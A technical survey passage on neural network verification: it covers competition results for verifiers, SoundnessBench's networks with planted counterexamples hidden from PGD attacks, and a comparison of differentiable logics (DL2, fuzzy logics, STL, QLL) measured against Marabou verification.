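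These percentages are probably too favourable to PGD. They count only violations that some tool found, and α,β-CROWN left 208 cases undecided. They also leave out the traffic signs, on which α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, Vibecheck 22, PyRAT one and the other tools none. The traffic-sign networks round internal values to −1 or 1. The gradient of this rounding is zero almost everywhere, which probably explains why ordinary gradient attacks fail. The selection of properties can also work against PGD, as it did when the power-grid benchmark's designers adjusted theirs until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded.

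SobolBox placed twelfth but took part in only 11 benchmarks, so its rank understates how well it did. Excluding safeNLP, it found 152 of the at least 165 violations in those benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, it found more violations than SuperSimple's PGD did.

It also did well on SAT ReLU, where each case encodes a logical puzzle whose answer the designer knows. The variables must be true or false, so a counterexample must consist entirely of ones and zeros. SobolBox has a mode that rounds its samples to these values, while PGD can reach such points only by hitting the input bounds. SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on this benchmark.

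SobolBox bases its "holds" answers on sampling, but the scoring treats them like proofs. On cGAN, a benchmark with image generators, it received credit for nine such answers, while no verifier could prove more than eight. Two others were wrong, and the penalties erased its entire score for that benchmark. If no other tool had found counterexamples in those two cases, SobolBox would have earned points for them as well.

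### Counterexamples planted where PGD overlooks them

SoundnessBench tests whether verifiers give false proofs. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to have a counterexample at a known point but to resist attacks everywhere else. Any verifier that proves such a network robust around that point must have a bug.

The procedure for planting a counterexample starts with a random input x₀ and a random label. It changes every number in x₀ by 98% to 100% of ε, which puts the new point close to a corner of the allowed region, and assigns that point the wrong class. Training combines two losses.

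The first loss applies at the planted point:

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01),

where s_right and s_wrong are the two classes' scores. It reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. Cross-entropy would keep increasing that lead and make the point easier for an attack to find.

The second loss is adversarial training around all the inputs. Because the two losses conflict, training the network against the newest PGD result often made it vulnerable to earlier ones. The team therefore trained on the PGD results from up to 300 recent passes through the data.

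They planted ten counterexamples in each of 26 small networks, then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with PGD using 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts. These attacks found a counterexample in 54 of the 260 cases. The team removed those cases, so the attacks fail on all 206 that remain.

The planted points lie in tiny misclassified regions. In two networks that the team examined, the points were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input, while ε was 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. PGD is unlikely to land in such a region, and gradients outside the region need not point toward it.

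Verifiers seldom found the planted counterexamples either, although most of them correctly left the cases undecided. But α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly reported up to ten false properties as proved. Both relied on a library that mishandled some average-pooling layers, and its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs.

The benchmark can still miss serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use bounds that were too narrow. Neither tool gave a false proof until the bounds were shrunk by 26% to 50%, depending on the network, so the benchmark did not detect smaller errors.

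Every SoundnessBench case in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) had a counterexample. The 2026 version had 60 cases on two new networks and mixed violated properties with true ones, so developers could no longer assume that the answer "holds" was always wrong. Five tools each proved 14 properties. SuperSimple's PGD found no violations, while n2v found 14, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. The winner's only penalty in the regular track came from this benchmark.

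PGD's score of 0 out of at least 45 is weak evidence of how often it fails on ordinary networks, because the designers trained these networks to defeat it. In the original benchmark, they also discarded every case in which it succeeded. The networks in that benchmark were also artificial, with 10 to 75 inputs and random labels.

Hidden counterexamples were also hard to produce. When Zhou and colleagues trained on only the latest PGD results, as ordinary adversarial training does, no planted counterexample stayed hidden in any of 20 training runs. The team checked only the regions where it had planted a counterexample, so those networks could still have hidden ones elsewhere.

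## Passing an attack compared with passing formal verification

Researchers designed the planted counterexamples in the previous section to defeat PGD. An attack can also fail on networks that nobody built to resist it, because its loss provides no useful gradient. One example is the group of networks trained with Gödel logic in the first section, which resisted an attack on most images but passed verification on none. Flinkow and colleagues trained these and other small image classifiers with several differentiable logics in a 2026 experiment, then attacked them and ran a complete verifier on the same properties.

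### Four properties, three datasets and two attacks

The team used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a new set of 340 small colour photographs of dice, each showing three faces. The dice network has one output per face number and can predict any combination of them. Each property in the table must hold for every image whose pixel values differ from those of a test image by at most ε.

| Property | Requirement | Dataset | ε |
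|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness | the true class's raw score is at least 0.7 | MNIST | 0.1 |
| Classification robustness | the true class has the highest score | MNIST | 0.2 |
| Clothing/footwear | an item of clothing scores higher as its true class than as any kind of footwear, and vice versa | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 |
| Exactly-One | the network predicts exactly one face of each opposite pair | Dice | 4/255 |

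A photograph showing three faces of a die always shows one face from each opposite pair, so a correct prediction automatically satisfies the last rule.

The comparison covered DL2, four fuzzy logics (Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager), and two logics with signed losses, which are negative when a property holds by a margin. Yager logic is a family that starts at Łukasiewicz logic and approaches Gödel logic. The signed logics were STL, a set of connectives that Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) designed in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* for robot tasks written in Signal Temporal Logic, and the team's own Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). Baseline networks learned from the labels alone.

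To limit the computation needed for verification, the team used networks with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels and one hidden fully connected layer. They trained each configuration five times with different random seeds and gave Marabou 30 seconds per image to prove or refute the property. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

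Marabou checked a fixed random subset of the test images. The paper does not give its size, but almost all the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results are multiples of 0.2%, which is what five runs on 100 images would produce. Most of the dice results fit the full test set of 68 images.

Each trained network underwent two AutoPGD attacks. One used the loss of the training logic, and the other always used QLL's loss. The table gives percentages averaged over the five runs. The two attack columns show constraint security.

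| Property | Training logic | Attack with own loss | Attack with QLL's loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Classification | DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Classification | STL | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Classification | QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| Clothing/footwear | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| Clothing/footwear | STL | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
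| Clothing/footwear | QLL | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Exactly-One | Gödel | 85.8 | 24.5 | 2.9 | 10.3 |
| Exactly-One | DL2 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Exactly-One | STL | 41.8 | 44.7 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Exactly-One | QLL | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 5.9 |

### How large the gap is

For classification robustness on MNIST, Gödel logic ranked best under the first attack and QLL ranked worst. Marabou's verification results reverse that order. Marabou refuted the property for 99.6% of the images it checked on the Gödel networks, and proved it for 46.0% of those it checked on the QLL networks.

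Timeouts make some of the gaps look larger than they are. The QLL networks resisted the attack on 67.7% of images, 21.7 points more than Marabou could verify, but Marabou left 30.0% undecided. It refuted the property for 24.0% of images, while the attack found counterexamples for 32.3%, so there is no evidence here that the attack missed any. At half the ε, Marabou proved the property for 88.2% of images and left 0.8% undecided.

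For DL2 and the clothing rule, timeouts cannot explain the whole gap, because Marabou refuted the rule on 32.4% of images, while the attack broke it on 0.2%.

The verified figures for this rule also include images that cannot fail. The team's list of clothing classes leaves out trousers, and bags belong to neither group, so the rule requires nothing of these two classes, which make up a fifth of Fashion-MNIST. Marabou proved the rule for 19.0% of images in every baseline run, which suggests that the subset contained 19 trousers and bags and that the baseline failed on almost everything else. Without those 19 images, DL2's verified share falls from 31% to about 15%, and QLL's from 87% to about 84%.

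Results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of QLL's 46.0% is 23.2 points, and that of DL2's 31.0% is 19.0 points.

### Whether one common attack closes the gap

Attacking with QLL's loss removes most of the gap on classification robustness and the clothing rule. The Gödel networks' constraint security falls from 94.7% to 0.3%. For DL2 on the clothing rule, it falls from 99.8% to 61.8%, which is below the 67.6% that Marabou either proved or left undecided. These counterexamples were therefore easy to find, unlike the planted ones, and the first attack missed them because it used a poor loss.

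On Exactly-One, the QLL networks resisted the common attack on 49.7% of images, but Marabou proved the property or left it undecided on only 20.6%, so the attack must have missed a counterexample on about 29%. A weaker dice rule, Not-Both, only forbids predicting two opposite faces together. The QLL networks resisted the attack on 95.3% of images under this rule, but they can satisfy it on at most 72.1%.

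One possible reason is that these attacks were short, with 30 steps and three restarts. Both dice rules also contain "or", so an attack has to push two scores in the right direction at once and may pick the wrong pair of faces. A mismatch between the attacked and the verified formula or region would produce the same pattern.

Flinkow and colleagues write that the gap between constraint security and verified satisfaction is consistently smaller with QLL. For Exactly-One, however, the gap is larger with QLL (36.8 points) than with STL (31.2 points), even with each logic's own attack.

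The common attack is also not neutral, because it uses the QLL loss, which only the QLL networks were trained against. On Exactly-One, attacks using the STL loss were slightly more effective against the STL networks than attacks using the QLL loss. A fairer test would attack each image using several losses and count it as secure only if every attack failed.

### Losses that go flat

As explained in the drone section, an attack that follows a DL2 or fuzzy loss can amount to a handful of random tests, because these losses are flat wherever the property holds. The results here closely fit this explanation. For the Gödel networks on MNIST, 95.3% of random inputs satisfied classification robustness, as did 94.7% of inputs from the networks' own attack. With Łukasiewicz logic on Not-Both, the attack did slightly worse than random testing, since 97.4% of its inputs satisfied the rule, compared with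 96.8% of random inputs.

A flat loss can also have no effect on training. On Not-Both, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks match the baseline in accuracy (83.8%), verified satisfaction (12.4%) and undecided cases (5.6%), with the same standard deviations, so the logical loss apparently changed nothing in them. Under attacks using their own losses, they still had a constraint security of 95.0% (Gödel) and 97.4% (Łukasiewicz), compared with 55.3% for both under the attack using QLL's loss.

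Strong classification robustness isolates the effect of DL2's cut-off at zero (see the DL2 section). STL and QLL have the same loss for this property. Marabou proved the property for 93.4% of images on the STL and QLL networks and refuted it for none. On the DL2 networks, Marabou proved it for 24.2% of images. Accuracy was almost identical, at 97.5% and 97.6%.

The cut-off affects training in two ways. It stops the attack from finding counterexamples, and it stops the weight update as soon as the property holds, whereas a signed loss keeps widening the margin. The experiment does not separate these effects. Training with a signed loss for the search and DL2's loss for the weights would separate them. The comparison also left out DL2's original search, which lowers the loss of the negated property.

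Satisfying this property is weak evidence that a network classifies images correctly. The STL and QLL networks satisfied it under attack on every test image, including the 2.5% they misclassified.

### Shadowing and the impossibility result

The connectives may be a second cause. If the value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two truth values, raising the larger one doesn't change the value of "A and B". Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem, because the smaller value hides any progress on the other. Their remedy is a property called shadow-lifting, which requires that when all the conditions joined by "and" have the same nonzero value, raising any one of them raises the value of the whole.

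They also showed that shadow-lifting rules out two ordinary logical laws together. "And" is idempotent if "A and A" has the same value as A, and associative if the grouping of conditions does not matter. Suppose a differentiable "and" obeyed both laws, and consider two lists of truth values for a small positive ε:

- 1, 1, 1 + ε
- 1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε

Associativity allows the equal values in each list to be grouped, and idempotence reduces each group to a single value. Both lists then become 1, 1 + ε, so the connective must give them the same result. But the second list is the first with one value raised, and near the point where all three values are equal, shadow-lifting requires the second list to give a higher result. No connective can therefore have all three properties.

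Each logic necessarily lacks at least one desirable property. The first six rows of the table come from *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024), which checked the properties with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof.

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
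| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Yager | no | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| STL | yes | no | yes |
| QLL | no | yes | yes |

STL's "and" is a weighted average in which conditions close to the minimum count most. Its value can fall when one of its conditions improves, and Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that this is true of any connective with all the properties they wanted. For example, suppose two conditions both have the value −1, where higher means closer to true, and ν = 3, as in their experiments. Raising the second condition to −0.6 lifts the combined value from −1 to −0.92, but raising it further to 0 lowers the combined value to −0.97. A search that follows this gradient can therefore make a nearly satisfied condition worse.

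Their own evidence for shadow-lifting came from a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two regions. In 25 runs per setting, the robot satisfied the task 20–25% sooner with the new connective than with the plain minimum. But without initial guidance, it found a feasible route in 60% of runs with the new connective, compared with 84% with the minimum.

### QLL's connectives

In QLL, lower values are truer, as in a loss. "x ≤ y" has the loss x − y, which is negative when the comparison holds. "Not" changes the sign, and the other two connectives are

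A and B: (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

A or B: −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)),

where a and b are the losses of A and B. The number p is the hardness. As p grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two losses, and "or" approaches the smaller.

The gradient of "and" with respect to a is e^(pa) / (e^(pa) + e^(pb)). The gradients with respect to a and b are shares that add up to 1. For "or", the share of a is e^(−pa) / (e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)), so the alternative closer to being true gets more weight. No share is ever exactly zero, which is a stronger form of shadow-lifting than the original definition, which applies only where the conditions are equal.

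Suppose A fails by 0.3 and B holds with 0.2 to spare. The table shows how different rules for "A and B" divide the gradient.

| Rule | Loss | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLL, p = 1 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| DL2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

DL2 adds the two losses and so would count both, but B's loss has already been cut off at zero.

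The earlier results table uses p = 5, but the 97.4% that Flinkow and colleagues highlight for the clothing rule comes from p = 1. Choosing the best p after verification slightly favours QLL, but even QLL's lowest result on this rule, 87.2%, is far above DL2's 31.0%.

For classification robustness, QLL's loss turns out to be a familiar one. The formula requires the true class c to score at least as high as every class i, including itself, so its loss is

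(1/p) · log Σ e^(p(yᵢ − y_c)).

With p = 1, QLL's loss for this property is exactly cross-entropy. With p = 5, it is the cross-entropy of the scores multiplied by 5, divided by 5. Apart from this scaling, the attack with QLL's loss is ordinary PGD, and training with it is standard adversarial training plus cross-entropy on the original images. QLL's lead on this property shows that the standard objective works much better than the flat losses that other logics derive from the same formula. The comparison had no separate baseline for adversarial training, which would have made this clear. QLL's contribution is a way to write similar losses for other rules.

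The link to cross-entropy also brings back the vanishing-gradient problem from the first section. The gradient never vanishes in exact arithmetic, but with p = 5, if the true class leads every other class by about 21 or more, the exponentials round to zero in single precision and so does the gradient.

### Which cause the results support

The data from Flinkow and colleagues give little support to their view that the weak results of the fuzzy logics confirm the importance of shadow-lifting. Product logic is shadow-lifting, yet Marabou proved classification robustness for none of its images, the same as for Gödel logic. DL2 is also shadow-lifting, but its 3.2% on Exactly-One is within the range of the four fuzzy logics, 2.9% to 5.9%. A simpler explanation for these failures is that all of these logics have losses that go flat.

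The choice of connectives seems to matter when the loss is signed. STL and QLL both have signed losses, but on MNIST Marabou proved classification robustness for 46.0% of images with QLL and none with STL. The authors attribute this to STL's gradients, which deviate more than QLL's from the direction of the maximum's gradient. Unlike QLL's, STL's "and" equals zero whenever its least satisfied condition is exactly zero. Comparing the true class with itself always gives zero, so the team had to remove that comparison from the STL version.

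QLL outperforms STL on only some properties. The two tie on strong classification robustness, where their losses are the same. On Not-Both, the best STL setting reached 82.4% verified satisfaction and the best QLL setting reached 82.9%. The authors concede that their experiments cannot fully separate the effect of a signed loss from the effect of connectives that approach the minimum and maximum.

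### What the adequacy theorem proves

In QLL, the logic mentioned in the DL2 section, every value of the loss has a logical meaning. Capucci and colleagues call this result adequacy.

In their logic, a proof has a numerical validity instead of being simply right or wrong. The basic statements are the network's outputs and the labels, each with a number attached. The rules of the logic combine these numbers as a proof is built, and the provability of a formula is the highest validity that its proofs can reach. Separately, the authors define the degree to which a network satisfies a formula at a given input as

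e^(−loss).

By the theorem, this degree equals the formula's provability. The degree is 0.74 at a loss of 0.3, 1 at a loss of 0, and 1.22 at a loss of −0.2. Lowering the loss always raises the degree of satisfaction, which is a reason to train on the loss even if it never reaches zero.

A degree of at least 1 corresponds to ordinary truth only in the limit where "and" and "or" become the maximum and minimum. At any finite p, the soft connectives shift the boundary. For example, if two alternatives each fail by 0.1, "A or B" is false, but with p = 5 its loss is 0.1 − (log 2)/5, or about −0.04, so its degree of satisfaction is 1.04. An attack on a QLL loss must therefore check the original formula before reporting success or failure.

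The shift is at least limited. Repeating a condition with "and" doubles a DL2 loss but adds only (log 2)/p to a QLL loss.

The theorem applies to propositional formulas, which describe the network at one fixed input. These formulas can express "for every class", because the list of classes is finite and can be written out with "and". "For every image within ε" ranges over infinitely many inputs, so it falls outside the theorem. PGD must therefore find an input, and the theorem describes how well the network satisfies the formula there. If PGD misses a counterexample, the degree of satisfaction is still correct for the input it found, but it doesn't reveal the violation elsewhere. The Gödel networks' attacks failed at the search step, so adequacy alone would not have prevented the gap.

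Capucci and colleagues plan to extend the logic with soft versions of "for every" and "there exists", interpreted as integrals over the inputs. Flinkow and colleagues name the lack of proved bounds as their biggest theoretical limitation, since no one has yet proved how low the measured loss must be to guarantee that the property holds. Such a bound would be valuable because calculating a loss takes much less computation than running a verifier.

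### Earlier comparisons and the limits of this one

In the 2023 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the weight of the logical loss. The automatic weighting of 2026 used the same target ratio of gradient lengths for every logic. This removes one source of bias but still disadvantages any logic that works best with a different ratio. The ratio is also undefined when the logical gradient is zero, as happens with flat losses.

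An earlier dice experiment showed a gap between resisting an attack and passing verification. *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, a poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, describes networks trained never to predict two opposite faces of a die, with ε = 16/255. The network trained with DL2 resisted the attack on 37.7% of test images, but Marabou proved the rule in none of the 49 reported cases. The network trained with a smooth logic, a forerunner of QLL built from similar connectives, resisted the attack on every image, and Marabou proved the rule in all 66 reported cases.

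That result is better than any 2026 result for the same rule, even though the later experiments used an ε one quarter as large. The poster gives one result per logic, while the 2026 figures are averages of five runs. On such a small dataset, results could easily differ more between individual networks than between logics.

*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* argues that experiments like these cannot give a principled answer about which logic to use. They can still rule out some choices, as the Gödel networks show. Ranking the better logics would need more data and larger networks. The 2026 team calls its experiments "purely demonstrative" because the models, datasets and rules are all far simpler than those in real applications.
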